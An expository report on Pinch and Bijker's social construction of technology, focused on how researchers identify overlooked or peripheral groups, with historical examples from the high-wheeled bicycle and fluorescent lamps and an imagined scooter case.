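# The Social Construction of Technology and the Problems of Peripheral Groups

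## What the method is for and where it came from

The social construction of technology (SCOT) is a method for studying how artifacts came to have the form they do. A researcher using it picks an artifact, such as a bicycle, a lamp, or a program that scores people, and asks why this design survived while its rivals disappeared, and who influenced the outcome. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the method in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Deborah Johnson explains in her encyclopedia entry *Social Construction of Technology* that the full phrase can also cover any theory in which social forces shape technology, while the acronym refers specifically to Pinch and Bijker's account. The distinguishing claim of that account is that one artifact can be radically different things to different groups of people.

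### The views it opposed

Johnson splits technological determinism into two claims. The first is that technology develops independently of society, either because engineers apply what scientists discover or because each invention grows out of the one before it. The second is that a technology, once people adopt it, has powerful effects on how they live. The historian Lynn White, for example, traced feudal society to the stirrup, and the political theorist Langdon Winner held that a society cannot have nuclear power without hierarchical organization.

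Constructivists reject the first claim outright. They accept a good part of the second, but add that society also influences technology. They agree that new devices depend on old ones, as computers depended on electricity and transistors, but deny that the older devices fixed what would come next. This disagreement matters in practice. If technology follows its own course, as Jacques Ellul's work seems to imply, nobody can redirect it, and there is little point in asking whom its makers ignored. That question is worth asking if the course depended on choices, because some people made them and others had no chance to.

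The linear model of innovation is the narrower idea that innovation happens in a sequence of stages. Pinch and Bijker reproduce a six-stage version that starts with basic research and runs through applied research and development to production. They found such models in the economics of innovation, where researchers studied a firm's research effort, management, marketing and almost everything else except the technology. Early sociologists of science had neglected scientific knowledge in much the same way, and Pinch and Bijker remark that what scientists produced made no difference to this work.

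Researchers have struggled to establish how much technology depends on science. Project Hindsight, funded by the US Defense Department, found that most technological growth came from mission-oriented projects and engineering rather than pure science. The National Science Foundation then funded Project TRACES, which found that most technological development stemmed from basic research. Each agency got a result that suited it, and critics faulted the methods of both studies. Pinch and Bijker conclude only that the importance of basic science probably varies a good deal from case to case.

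Historians of technology did examine the devices themselves, but mostly the successful ones. Pinch and Bijker cite another scholar's count of nine articles on failed innovations in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture*. Someone who reads only about successes will tend to see each as leading to the next, with the present as the goal, and to assume that a technology's merits fully explain its success.

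Pinch and Bijker's counterexample is Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. Many histories start with its technical virtues and treat the rest of the plastics industry as following from them. But hardly anybody recognized the material as a marvel when the Bakelite process was published in 1909, and that changed little over the next ten years or so. During the First World War, the market prospects for synthetic plastics got worse. In 1918, the dumping of war supplies of phenol, an ingredient of Bakelite, allowed its price to stay low enough to compete with celluloid and similar materials. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether Bakelite would have become prominent without the cheap phenol. The case shows that the technical virtues Bakelite had from the start cannot alone explain when it succeeded. It gives weaker support to the rest of their argument, because the glut of phenol was an accident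 of supply and had little to do with what any group thought Bakelite was for.

Pinch and Bijker want researchers to explain an artifact's success and never use it as the explanation. They replace the linear model of development with a "multi-directional" one, which alternates between variation (several designs exist side by side) and selection (some of them die out). In hindsight, one can always simplify this into a linear history that makes the losing designs look like aberrations, but some losing bicycle designs sold, while a celebrated ancestor of the modern bicycle failed commercially. Klein and Kleinman write in *The Social Construction of Technology* that this approach assumes artifacts are underdetermined, meaning that several designs are possible and the one that results could have been different.

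### What it took from the sociology of science

Sociologists had already tried this kind of explanation on scientific facts. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor proposed the "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge. The SOCI 325 course slides *David Bloor & the strong programme* list four requirements for its explanations, that they be causal, impartial, symmetrical and reflexive. They should give the causes of beliefs, cover true and false beliefs alike, use the same kinds of cause for both, and apply to sociology as well.

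Symmetry, the requirement that matters most for SCOT, is Bloor's rule that sociologists must explain correct and mistaken beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Physicists came to believe in X-rays, which exist, and some of them for a time believed in N-rays, which do not. The rule forbids explaining the first belief by the fact that X-rays are real and the second by ambition or wishful thinking. If training, reputation and trust in instruments help to explain the belief in N-rays, the sociologist has to look for causes of that kind behind the belief in X-rays too, though the particular causes may differ.

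Bloor allowed that causes other than social ones help produce beliefs. Pinch and Bijker, summarizing the programme, made the stronger claim that sociologists look for the explanation in the social world and not in the natural world. A reader could take that to mean that nature has no influence on beliefs. According to Johnson, constructivists disagree about whether nature has a fixed character apart from human ideas of it, and many set the question aside because their studies do not depend on it.

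The word "relativism" raises the same worry. It appears in the name of SCOT's more direct model, Harry Collins's Empirical Programme of Relativism. Collins (1998), in *What's wrong with relativism?*, credits the physicist Jean Bricmont, a critic, with seeing that the word covers two positions. Philosophical relativism is the view that the truth of a proposition depends on who interprets it. Methodological relativism is a working rule that researchers set aside the question of who was right while explaining how people came to agree. Pinch calls this rule the minimum that empirical research in the field requires, and holds that Collins had in effect adopted it by 1981. SCOT needs only the methodological kind, so a historian using it can think the modern bicycle is a better machine than its rivals, as long as they don't use that opinion to explain why it won.

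Collins's programme turned symmetry into a three-stage procedure, and its practitioners mostly studied ongoing scientific disputes, where they could interview the people involved. At the first stage, the researcher shows that a finding is open to more than one interpretation. In one of Pinch and Bijker's examples, the physicist Henry Hill made measurements in 1975 that seemed to show that the Sun was oscillating at several frequencies. By 1978 six groups had reported negative results, but they had used different techniques, and comparing their results with Hill's required theoretical assumptions about processes in the Sun's photosphere. Hill rejected those assumptions, arguing that everybody had measured correctly and that the theory linking the measurements was wrong.

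The example shows that negative results did not compel Hill to give up, but not that the evidence was evenly balanced. Pinch and Bijker themselves say that a convincing case would have to go through all the technical arguments.

Scientists usually reach agreement, and at the second stage the researcher looks for the social mechanisms that produce it by narrowing the range of interpretations until the controversy stops. The third stage relates those mechanisms to the wider society. In 1984 nobody had done this for any piece of contemporary science.

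One objection to the sociology of science was that working technology, such as aircraft, proves the science behind it true and leaves sociologists nothing to explain. The sociologist Michael Mulkay replied that people can build working devices on false theories. Pinch and Bijker found this reply unsatisfying, partly because it didn't explain the devices' success. They proposed studying technology in the same way as science.

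### The three stages, applied to artifacts

At the first stage, the researcher now shows that an artifact is flexible both in how people interpret it and in how it can be designed. Flexibility of design is harder to show. Mulkay had pointed out that it is easy to show that the social meaning of television varies from one setting to another, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television also varies. Pinch and Bijker claim to meet this harder test because, in their cases, different interpretations led to different machines.

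The second stage changes more when the method moves from science to technology. In a scientific dispute, the researcher can often follow a single group, the scientists most closely involved, who both produce the knowledge and come to agree on it. Collins called this group the core set. Pinch and Bijker found no equivalent in technology. Makers, buyers, users and opponents may each settle on a view of the artifact at a different time, or never, so the researcher has to follow several groups and the study is less neat than one of science. The method therefore includes people outside the workshop, but the researcher has to decide whose views belong in the artifact's history and can leave people out by deciding carelessly.

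For the third stage, Pinch and Bijker propose that a group's social and political situation shapes its norms and values, which influence the meaning the group gives to the artifact, and that different meanings lead to different lines of design. They offer this as a way forward and do not claim to have completed it. They also acknowledge that SCOT was still in its early empirical stages and drew on six historical case studies by Bijker and two colleagues, while Collins's programme rested on a well-established body of research.

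### The basic terms

The examples in this table come from one imagined case in which a company rents out electric scooters in a city and riders leave them on the sidewalk.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The made thing under study. | The artifact is the rental scooter. |
| Relevant social group | People or organizations, organized or not, who share the same set of meanings for an artifact. | Commuters all see the scooter as a quick way to the station. |
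| Peripheral group | A relevant social group with little or no say over the artifact's design. | Blind pedestrians know the scooter as a thing to trip over, and the company has never consulted them. |
| Perceived problem | A difficulty that at least one group sees in an artifact; nothing counts as a problem until some group sees it as one. | A scooter lying across the sidewalk is a problem for pedestrians and not for the rider who left it there. |
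| Interpretative flexibility | The openness of an artifact to different meanings and, because of them, to different designs. | Seen as transport, the scooter needs a bigger battery; seen as an obstacle, it needs a lock that works only at a rack. |
| Stabilization | The degree to which a group takes one form of the artifact for granted. | Riders stop mentioning the rack lock because every scooter has one. |
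| Closure | The end of a dispute over an artifact, reached when the groups concerned regard the problem as solved or gone. | Riders and pedestrians both come to think that the racks have dealt with the clutter. |
| Wider context | The laws, norms, institutions, markets and politics around an artifact. | The city issues permits to scooter companies and can withdraw them. |
| Algorithmic system | Software that ranks, scores, decides or generates, together with the people, data and rules through which it operates. | A program suspends riders who park badly, and company staff hear their appeals. |

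Pinch and Bijker write that "less obvious social groups" may need a place in the analysis beside consumers and users, and they give the opponents of cycling as an example. This report uses "peripheral", which is not the founders' term, to mean only that a group lacks influence over design. A peripheral group can still be large, badly hurt or very vocal. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* points out that actors can belong to more than one relevant social group, so an engineer at the scooter company may also be one of the pedestrians who have to step around its scooters.

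### How the approach developed, and how to judge its results

Pinch and Bijker published their paper in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. In 1987 they reprinted it alongside other new work on technology in *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, a collection they edited with the historian Thomas Hughes. Bijker's 1995 book *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* added three detailed case studies and a fuller theory, including the idea of a technological frame (roughly, the goals, theories and practices that guide a group's dealings with an artifact). Bijker also had political purposes. In a 1993 article that Johnson quotes, he described the science and technology studies of the 1980s as "an academic detour to collect ammunition" for struggles with authorities.

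Pinch and Bijker write that the model's function is "primarily heuristic", meaning that it helps a researcher bring out the relevant aspects of a case. They built it from case studies and did not want anyone to force the data into it. They add that it also has explanatory and theoretical aims.

Because the scheme is a search aid and makes no predictions, a case cannot confirm or refute it. It should be judged by whether it helps researchers find groups, problems and abandoned designs that a straight-line history would miss. By that test, overlooking a group is a serious failure, and the groups easiest to overlook are those with no say in the design. The causal claims in a study still need evidence, which the scheme cannot supply. For example, a historian who writes that a manufacturer lowered a wheel because older riders were afraid of falling needs letters, patents, advertisements or other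 sources to support the claim.

*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, follows Bijker's 1995 book in dividing the work into three research steps, of which the first is to describe the artifact through the eyes of each relevant group. In practice it helps to divide the work more finely:

1. Choose the artifact and the period, and list the designs that competed, including those that failed.
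2. Find the groups for whom the artifact has a meaning, whether or not they had any say in it. Split a group if its members turn out to see different things.
3. Describe each group in some detail, with what the artifact is to its members and what they use it for, if they use it at all.
4. List the problems each group sees.
5. For each problem, list the solutions people proposed, legal and moral ones as well as technical ones, and find out which of them changed the design.
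6. Judge, group by group, how far one form of the artifact has stabilized, and whether the dispute has closed.
7. Relate the meanings, and the way the dispute ended, to the wider context.

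## Finding the groups, including those with no say in the design

Pinch and Bijker admit in a footnote that there is no "cookbook recipe" for identifying a social group. They offer three questions instead, and it helps to take them in order.

The researcher first asks whether the artifact has any meaning for the members of a group. Buyers and users meet this test, and so do people who hate the artifact.

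The next question is whether these people share the same set of meanings. Pinch and Bijker call this the key requirement for a group, so thousands of strangers can form one.

Last, the researcher asks whether splitting the group would explain the artifact's development better. The focus shifts here from what people think to explaining a history of designs, so whether a subgroup is treated separately will probably depend on whether any manufacturer built something for it. Anyone who cares about peripheral groups therefore has reason to split a group on other grounds too, for instance because the artifact injures only some of its members.

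After finding a group, the researcher describes it in detail, because general statements about "consumers" explain very little. The riders of the Ordinary, the high-wheeled bicycle later nicknamed the penny-farthing, were young men with money and nerve, among them clerks, schoolmasters and university dons. They rode mainly for sport. These details help explain why they put up with a machine that was hard to mount and easy to fall from.

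The chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* uses a stricter test of meaning, in which a group counts when its members "explicitly" attribute a meaning to the artifact. Researchers find these groups by looking for people who mention the artifact in the same way. This method works for anyone who wrote or talked about bicycles, but it works badly for people who just got out of the way.

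### The anti-cyclists

The opponents of cycling meet the test of meaning, as their conduct shows. The Reverend L. Meadows White, who wrote a book about cycle touring, reported that people threw stones at him, pushed sticks into his wheels and threw caps into the machinery, and that this happened often in some districts. Pinch and Bijker remark that the bicycle had clearly taken on meaning for such people.

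The anti-cyclists may not all have given the bicycle the same meaning. White had the most trouble when he rode through a village just after school closed, so many of his attackers were presumably children. A boy with a stick may have seen the bicycle as a moving target, a carter as something that frightened his horse, and a farm laborer as a rich man's toy. Pinch and Bijker quote only White, so "anti-cyclists" is a provisional label, based on the attackers' behavior rather than their views. To test whether they shared a meaning, a historian would need evidence of those views, such as assault cases in the local courts or villagers' letters to the newspaper.

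The label is still useful. Pinch and Bijker do not link the stone-throwing to any change in the machine, but they include these people in its history, so their notion of a group covers more than customers. The villagers had no say in the design, but they had some power over riders, since a stick in the front wheel of an Ordinary could pitch the rider head first over the handlebars.

### Women and the high-wheeled bicycle

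Pinch and Bijker use women cyclists as their example of splitting a group. In the days of the Ordinary, convention allowed women to ride tricycles but not bicycles. In 1885 a magazine's advice columnist told a young woman that "the mere fact of riding a bicycle is not in itself sinful", and that it might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on Sunday. Manufacturers saw women as future customers. A reviewer at the 1890 Stanley Exhibition, a cycle show, noticed so many "safeties" (the lower bicycles that replaced the Ordinary) adapted for ladies that cycling seemed to be growing popular with them. Historians who treat all cyclists as one group have trouble explaining why anybody built bicycles for women.

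All of this evidence comes from other people: a columnist who gave permission and a trade reviewer who looked over the stands. The young woman had written to the magazine, but Pinch and Bijker quote only the reply.

"Women" was also more than one group. Some rode tricycles and may have been content with them, some presumably wanted to ride a bicycle but didn't dare, and some did ride one. *Mobile Devices of Resistance*, by Jungnickel, describes how women who cycled met with verbal and sometimes physical abuse, and how their ordinary clothes caught in the wheels and tangled in the pedals. Some Victorians responded by patenting "convertible" cycle wear. The social norms behind this belong to the wider context, but a historian looking for groups would miss these clothing patents by searching only bicycle patents for women's problems.

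Price kept out another group. Klein and Kleinman point out that laborers could not afford some of the earliest bicycles, so designers could not have taken their wishes into account. If no manufacturer designed for laborers, the splitting test gives no reason to treat them as a separate group, although bicycles surely meant something to laborers who saw clerks riding them.

### Could anyone know in advance which groups to split?

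Pinch and Bijker add that treating women as a separate group would not be useful for every technology. For example, they did not expect it to help with fluorescent lamps. Bijker and his colleagues had studied the lamp, so this was an informed guess, but Pinch and Bijker give no argument for it.

There was at least one reason to doubt it, since efficient "daylight" fluorescent tubes gave off too little red light and made red carpets look brown and complexions look dirty. General Electric's *The Magazine of Light* (1948) announced a new "soft white" tube, developed through years of research, and recommended it as particularly flattering to complexions and good for the look of food. The main article in the same issue is about relighting the house of a Mrs. Green, and the introduction assumes that the homemaker who chooses the lamps is a woman.

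This fits a longer history of American lamp makers selling electric light to women as a beauty aid, which Petty (2014) traces from the late 1920s in *Threats and Promises*. Most of her evidence concerns incandescent bulbs, including pastel ones designed for women in the 1950s. But she also reproduces a 1943 advertisement in which Sylvania, another manufacturer, promised homeowners fluorescent light after the war. The advertisement showed a woman holding a lamp fixture, first in a factory and then in her kitchen.

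General Electric treated women as a distinct audience and sold the soft white tube partly on how it made faces look. This doesn't show that women asked for the tube, or that the company had them in mind more than restaurants and food shops, and Petty says there is little evidence of how women responded to the marketing. But the evidence is not much weaker than the reviewer's impression of the ladies' bicycles in 1890, which Pinch and Bijker thought good enough.

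The analyst cannot know in advance whether splitting a group by sex will be useful. A split is useful if it explains designs, and an analyst who has decided not to look for women is unlikely to notice the designs that makers aimed at them. Its usefulness can also depend on the dispute. Bijker's later account of the fluorescent lamp describes how lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled how much power it should use, and the customer's sex has no obvious bearing on that dispute.

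It is safer to start by dividing a provisional group by sex, age, income, disability and anything else that might affect how a person deals with the artifact. The researcher then looks for evidence about each part and merges the parts if they turn out to see the artifact the same way. For lighting, even "women" may be too large a group. Petty notes that the industry developed products to enhance white skin, so a historian of flattering light would have to ask what those products did for everyone else.

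### Snowballs, and who is missing from them

Bijker's 1995 book gives two rules for finding groups, "roll a snowball" and "follow the actors". To roll a snowball, the researcher interviews a few people who matter to the artifact, asks them who else does, and interviews those people in turn until no new names come up. For an older artifact, documents have to replace the interviews, so the historian notes every group mentioned in a trade journal or patent suit, then looks for that group's own papers. Following the actors means letting people describe their own group and the others in their own categories.

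Bijker wanted this method to keep historians from reading the present back into the past, and people at the time often drew distinctions that a later observer would never think of. The method can also turn up things the researcher was not looking for. In *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, Christina Prell studies Connected Kids, an online directory of youth services in Troy, New York. By listening to the people involved, she came to see how much depended on who had access to money and equipment.

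Ending the search when no new names come up can leave out affected groups. Suppose a researcher starts with the engineers at the scooter company imagined earlier. They name the riders, a battery supplier and the city's permit office. The permit office names a rival company and a business association, and these name the engineers again. The search ends there, and nobody has mentioned blind pedestrians because none of these people deals with any. The researcher has found everyone these groups name, but still doesn't know how many other people the scooters affect.

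Archives have the same bias. A group appears in them if its members wrote something or somebody else wrote about them, and somebody kept the paper. Companies keep files, so they are easier to find in archives than children with sticks. Pinch and Bijker suggest that citation data may help identify groups in some cases, but these data cover only people who publish.

Two accounts of the bicycle give some idea of how much the result can vary. Klein and Kleinman compare the 1984 paper, which explains the bicycle's development mainly through two groups of potential customers, with Bijker's 1995 version, which gives manufacturers more prominence and also considers Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. They ask whether a larger snowball sample is a better one. Their main worry is that other people may have shut a group out of the design process so thoroughly that the researcher never learns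 of the group or why it was excluded. Prell interviewed 37 people directly involved in Connected Kids. That is a sensible way to study how a project came about, but it could not include a teenager in Troy who had never heard of the project.

Researchers can add categories of their own, as Bijker did. Klein and Kleinman would go further and start with categories that earlier studies have found useful, partly to see whom the search has missed.

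### Bystanders and implicated actors

In *Reframing social groups, closure, and stabilization in the social construction of technology* (2005), the communication scholar Lee Humphreys sorts relevant groups by their stake in the artifact into producers, advocates, users and bystanders. Producers make their living from it. Advocates promote it, fight it or try to regulate it. Users have a stake in what it does for them. Bystanders are everyone else affected by other people's use of it, such as passengers in a railway carriage who overhear a stranger's phone call.

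A bystander is in a worse position than a dissatisfied customer, who can at least refuse to buy the product. Bystanders don't return products or answer customer surveys, so a company can sell something for years without learning that it bothers them. They also tend to encounter the product briefly and one at a time, which makes it hard for them to organize. Those who do organize become advocates, and a researcher can easily mistake their views for those of all bystanders.

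The villagers who watched White ride past were bystanders, though those with stones were perhaps becoming advocates. Women in the years of the Ordinary fit less well. They weren't users, because convention kept them off the machine, but those who wanted to ride were hardly bystanders either. Anyone who uses the four categories should add a fifth for excluded users.

The sociologist Adele Clarke used the term "implicated actors" for people whom a technology affects, or whom others claim to represent, but who are silent or absent where others make the decisions. Clarke and Theresa Montini applied the idea to the abortion pill RU486 in a 1993 article. They compared the positions of scientists, drug companies, physicians, politicians and campaigners on both sides. All of these groups had views about the women who would take the pill, but the women themselves had hardly any part in the argument.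 Clarke later distinguished people who are present but whom the powerful ignore or silence from people who are absent and appear in the discussion only as others describe them. Mrs. Green, the homemaker in General Electric's magazine, is somewhere in between. She was a real person, but readers learned of her delight in her new lamps from General Electric, which wanted to sell more lamps.

Implicated actors may suffer from an artifact without knowing that it exists, as when a program scores people and nobody tells them. By the 1984 rules they are not yet a relevant group, because the artifact means nothing to them. Clarke's term lets the researcher include them in the meantime. The researcher can also use minutes and advertisements to study how those involved in the design talk about the absent people, without inventing opinions for people who left none.

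### Winner's charge and the replies to it

The best-known attack on the method is *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner credits the constructivists with looking closely at how devices come about, but complains that they neglect how those devices affect people, ignore deeper causes in culture and the economy, and avoid saying whether any of it is good or bad.

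Winner asks who decides which groups are relevant. People without a voice in the design may still have to live with the result. Others may have been suppressed or deliberately excluded. Some choices never come up for debate, so a researcher who studies disputes will miss them. He saw the same weakness in pluralist political science, which treated politics as an open contest between interest groups. Its critics had answered that power also lies in deciding which issues are contested.

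Pinch and Bijker (1984) explicitly allow for unorganized groups and include the anti-cyclists, so their method does not exclude the weak by definition. But an inclusive definition does not help a researcher find these groups, because a snowball sample that starts at the factory will still yield people connected to the factory.

The founders were also aware of the issue. *Do not despair* (Bijker, 1990) describes a live television broadcast about the Cypress Structure, a double-decked freeway in Oakland, California, that collapsed in the 1989 earthquake. A man in the audience confronted a panel of experts. He said that he had been the first to help the people in their cars and that he lived in the houses the experts always drove past, but "nobody came to me and asked how it was". Bijker thought that the earthquake had revealed what held the freeway together, as students of technology try to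 do with bicycles and subway systems. The story appeared three years before Winner's essay, so it is not a reply to it. It supports Winner at least as well as it supports Bijker, because the man had lived there all along and the experts heard from him only after the freeway had collapsed and he had access to a microphone.

According to Klein and Kleinman, Bijker addressed the problem of missing groups in his 1995 book by telling researchers to use their judgment about which groups to include, since his scheme was only an aid to research. This advice is reasonable, but researchers can't judge whether to include a group they haven't heard of.

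Prell presents the technological frame, another idea from the same book, as Bijker's response to several critics, including Winner. In her account, a frame forms as people interact over an artifact and come to share an interpretation of it. People who don't interact over the artifact therefore have no frame, so a researcher cannot use the concept to find them. The concept can help explain why others overlooked them. For example, engineers whose goals and tests all concern the rider may unintentionally overlook pedestrians. But a researcher must already know that pedestrians are affected before asking why the engineers overlooked them.

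Perhaps the most promising reply is to do better studies. In 1996 Ronald Kline and Pinch included an anti-car movement in their study of the car in the rural United States. Klein and Kleinman were not satisfied, because the study attributed the movement's failure to the advantages of the car, which had become too clear to resist. This breaks the method's own rule that a researcher must not explain an artifact's success by its merits. Some people surely went on objecting, and the study doesn't explain why their objections came to nothing. A researcher can find a peripheral group and describe it fairly, but still stop short of explaining its defeat.

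The criticism of how researchers search for groups still holds, and the replies do not fix the problem. But researchers who try to speak for silent people may credit them with interests they would not recognize. Klein and Kleinman mention the case of a supposed group that is really a mixed collection of people for whom somebody claims to speak, and the researcher can easily be that person. The best protection is to keep two lists, one of people the artifact affects, with evidence of the effect, and one of groups whose view of the artifact the researcher can document.

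### A procedure for finding missing groups

Snowball sampling is still the place to start, since it quickly finds most of the people with influence. When it stops producing new names, the researcher starts another sample with someone who has little influence, such as a neighbor, a person the artifact has injured or someone who gave up using it, and asks who else has had trouble. The researcher then looks in places where people outside these social circles leave traces.

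| Where to look | Who may turn up |
|---|---|
| Streets, homes and workplaces where people meet the artifact without having chosen it | Bystanders |
| Court files, accident reports, insurance claims, letters to newspapers, reports of vandalism | Opponents and people the artifact has injured |
| Products and tricks for coping with the artifact, such as patented cycle wear | Users whom the design fits badly |
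| Prices, rules and customs that keep people from using it | Excluded users |
| Advertisements, minutes and market research in which makers describe people who are not there | Implicated actors |
| The same artifact in another town, country or decade | Groups that organized there and not here |

The last row needs some explanation. Klein and Kleinman cite Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power and development agency. Local farm groups, which existed because of earlier agricultural programs unrelated to electricity, had a large influence on the agency. The same project elsewhere would have met different groups, or none. If blind pedestrians sued one city over its scooters but took no action in another, the most likely reason is that only the first city had an association of blind people. The lack of action in the second city would be weak evidence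 that blind pedestrians there did not mind the scooters.

The researcher then applies the tests of meaning, sharing and splitting to everyone the search finds. People stay on the list of affected people if there is evidence that the technology affected them but no evidence of what they thought of it.

Although no rule can establish that the search is complete, the researcher can reasonably stop once the two snowball samples overlap, each of Humphreys's categories and the added one for excluded users contains either a documented group or a written reason why it is empty, and the last few sources have added no group and no problem. If money runs out sooner, the researcher should state whom the study did not reach, so that readers don't assume those people had no objections. The search has to start again if the artifact moves to a new place or people put it to a new use.

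A researcher may have missed a group if the study covers only people who made, sold or bought the technology, or if it refers throughout to a group such as "the public" or "the homemaker" but never quotes a member. Features and accessories that no known group wanted, or damage that nobody can explain, also suggest that the researcher has overlooked someone's problem.

An outcome that suits everyone in the story is also suspicious. In Bijker's account of the fluorescent lamp, as Klein and Kleinman retell it, the lamp manufacturers and the electricity companies settled on a high-intensity lamp that kept customers buying both bulbs and power, rather than a high-efficiency design that would have let households buy less electricity. Bijker mentions only in passing that nobody had informed the public.

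## From a group's problem to a change in design

After listing the groups, a researcher finds out what each of them disliked about the artifact. Pinch and Bijker count a difficulty as a problem only if some group sees it as one. Anyone who came off a high-wheeled bicycle had a long way to fall. That was a serious problem for an older man who wanted to visit his daughter in the next town, but much less of one for a young man who rode partly to show his daring.

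The rule is about explaining designs. Makers respond to problems that somebody has noticed, so a historian who wants to explain a change has to find out who noticed what. Unnoticed hazards can still do harm. Suppose a brake has a hidden flaw, and riders who crash because of it blame their own clumsiness. Their injuries belong in the history as effects of the machine, but they can't explain why a maker redesigned the brake if the maker never learned of the flaw. The flaw might still have determined which make survived, if enough injured riders bought a different one the next time. The rule works poorly in cases like this, where people notice a problem (they keep crashing) but not the flaw that causes it.

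### The map of groups, problems and solutions

Pinch and Bijker apply the rule by drawing a map. They put the artifact in the middle and the groups around it, then draw each group's problems around that group and the possible solutions around each problem. The completed map is a network, because two groups can share a problem, one solution can deal with several problems, and a solution that suits one group can cause problems for another. Pinch and Bijker filled in only part of the map for the Ordinary, and they explain in a note beneath it that they had no room for all the groups, problems and solutions.

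The pedals of the Ordinary turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by the circumference of the wheel. A 54-inch wheel covered about 14 feet per turn, and a 36-inch wheel only about 9.4 feet. A rider who wanted more speed bought a bigger wheel, up to the limit set by the length of his legs. The large wheel put him high up and almost directly above the front axle, so a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars.

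Gearing offered a solution. If a chain runs from a 20-tooth sprocket at the pedals to a 10-tooth one at the wheel, the wheel turns twice for every turn of the pedals, so a 27-inch wheel goes as far as a 54-inch wheel that the pedals turn directly.

| Group | Problem with the Ordinary | Solution | Resulting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men who rode for sport | They wanted to go faster. | A bigger front wheel and a lighter frame | Taller and lighter Ordinaries, from the 1870s |
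| Riders who feared a fall, older men among them | The rider sat too high and too far forward. | A big front wheel, with the rider further back and levers to reach the pedals | Xtraordinary (1878) |
| The same riders | The same problem | A smaller front wheel, also driven by levers | Facile (1879) |
| The same riders | The same problem | Another modified high-wheeler | Club Safety (1885) |
| The same riders | The same problem | Low wheels, with a chain to the rear one | Lawson's Bicyclette (1879), and later the Rover (1885) |
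| The same riders | The same problem | A third wheel | Tricycles, from the late 1870s |
| Women who wanted to ride | Skirts made the machine impossible to ride, and convention forbade it. | Tricycles, new clothing, and bicycles built to suit skirts | Ladies' safety bicycles, on show by 1890 |
| Villagers who opposed cycling | Unknown; perhaps frightened horses, or the riders themselves | None in the design | None |

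Some parts of the table are better established than others. Historians can examine surviving machines and date them from patents and catalogues, but they have more difficulty establishing who bought a Facile and whether fear of falling was the reason. Elderly men who didn't ride because the Ordinary frightened them had little reason to write to a cycling paper about it.

The villagers had some kind of grievance, but nobody built a bicycle to address it, so their row lists no machine. A historian who started with the machines and worked back to the groups would have left that row out.

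Some groups are missing from the map altogether. *Disability and cycling technology* describes how disabled people have taken an active part in developing cycles and adapting them to particular needs. A fuller map would include disabled people and the problems they had that non-disabled riders did not.

### One machine with two meanings

The *Daily Telegraph* called bicycling "a healthy and manly pursuit". For the young men who rode the Ordinary, the difficulty was probably part of the appeal, since mounting it and staying on showed skill and nerve in public. The same tall wheel put off people who only wanted to arrive safely. In his 1995 book, Bijker even treats the Ordinary as two artifacts, the "Macho Machine" and the "Unsafe Machine", although it was physically one bicycle.

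Each meaning led to its own line of designs. Makers who thought of the bicycle as a racing machine enlarged the front wheel and lightened the rest. Makers who thought of it as a dangerous machine moved the rider back or lower, and some started again with two low wheels. Pinch and Bijker's claim that groups can disagree even about whether a machine works depends on this divergence. An Ordinary with a large front wheel worked well for a long-legged racer but didn't work at all for a man who couldn't climb onto it.

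It is less clear how much the display of daring mattered apart from speed, because a big wheel provided both. The racers' later switch to the safety bicycle gives a rough test. They changed over quickly once they found that it was faster as well as safer. The National Cyclists' Union, the governing body of the British sport, held its first championships for safeties in 1889 and abandoned those for Ordinaries in 1893, after hardly anyone had competed in the 1892 races. Men who mainly wanted to look brave would presumably have kept the taller machine longer. So speed probably mattered more to racers than displaying daring, though championship records don't cover the young men who rode to impress people in the park.

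### Where groups and solutions conflict

Once the map is filled in, a researcher can see which demands on the artifact were incompatible, most obviously speed and safety. While the pedals turned the front wheel directly, reducing its diameter by an inch brought the rider slightly nearer the ground but shortened the distance traveled per turn of the pedals by about three inches. Racers and nervous riders therefore wanted different machines, and no single wheel could satisfy both. A chain and sprockets removed this conflict by making a low wheel as fast as a high one, so a maker could hope to sell the same basic machine to both groups.

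Lower wheels shook the rider more because a small wheel drops further into each rut. The air tire later solved this problem.

People who agree on a problem can still fight over the solution. Modified high-wheelers, which Pinch and Bijker call "safety Ordinaries", and low-wheelers with chains both promised fewer bad falls, and their makers wanted the same customers. According to Pinch and Bijker, such conflicts often end in patent suits. Court records are therefore a good source on these conflicts, although the parties are usually businesses and riders who fall seldom appear.

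A moral conflict arose when women wanted to ride the high-wheeler. They could not ride it in a long skirt, and women in trousers scandalized people. A designer could avoid the problem by building a different machine, but a change in attitudes to women's trousers would have solved it without one. Groups with little influence may be easier to find in moral conflicts than in commercial ones, because somebody usually told them in print how to behave.

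### Why the history has many branches

The map has many branches because most problems have more than one possible solution. Besides the machines in the table, the Kangaroo of the mid-1880s kept the drive on the front wheel but geared it up with chains, and the American Star put the small wheel in front. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* points out that many machines existed side by side and had an equal claim to the name "bicycle". People at the time saw them as very different machines and as serious rivals.

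With hindsight, a historian can easily turn this history into a single line of development. The historian starts with the modern bicycle, notes its low wheels and its chain to the rear one, and looks for the earliest machine with both, which is Lawson's Bicyclette. The historian then draws a line from the boneshaker (the heavy pedal bicycle of the 1860s) through the Ordinary and the Bicyclette to the present, and leaves out everything else, including the safety Ordinaries.

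The dates and sales do not fit this story well. The Club Safety, another modified high-wheeler, appeared in 1885, six years after the Bicyclette. If the Bicyclette had already made the better design clear to everyone, manufacturers would have had little reason to bring out such a machine. The Bicyclette also failed commercially, and a sensible buyer in 1880 might well have chosen the Facile.

Linear histories of technology are hard to avoid, even for people who argue against them. In his 1995 book, Bijker asks how one can understand the high-wheeler, "this detour", as part of the construction of the safety bicycle. He wants to explain the high-wheeler, but calling it a detour treats the safety bicycle as the destination, and nobody riding a high-wheeler in 1875 was trying to get to a safety bicycle. Racers would not have considered the tall wheel a detour, because it was the simplest way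 to go fast without gears.

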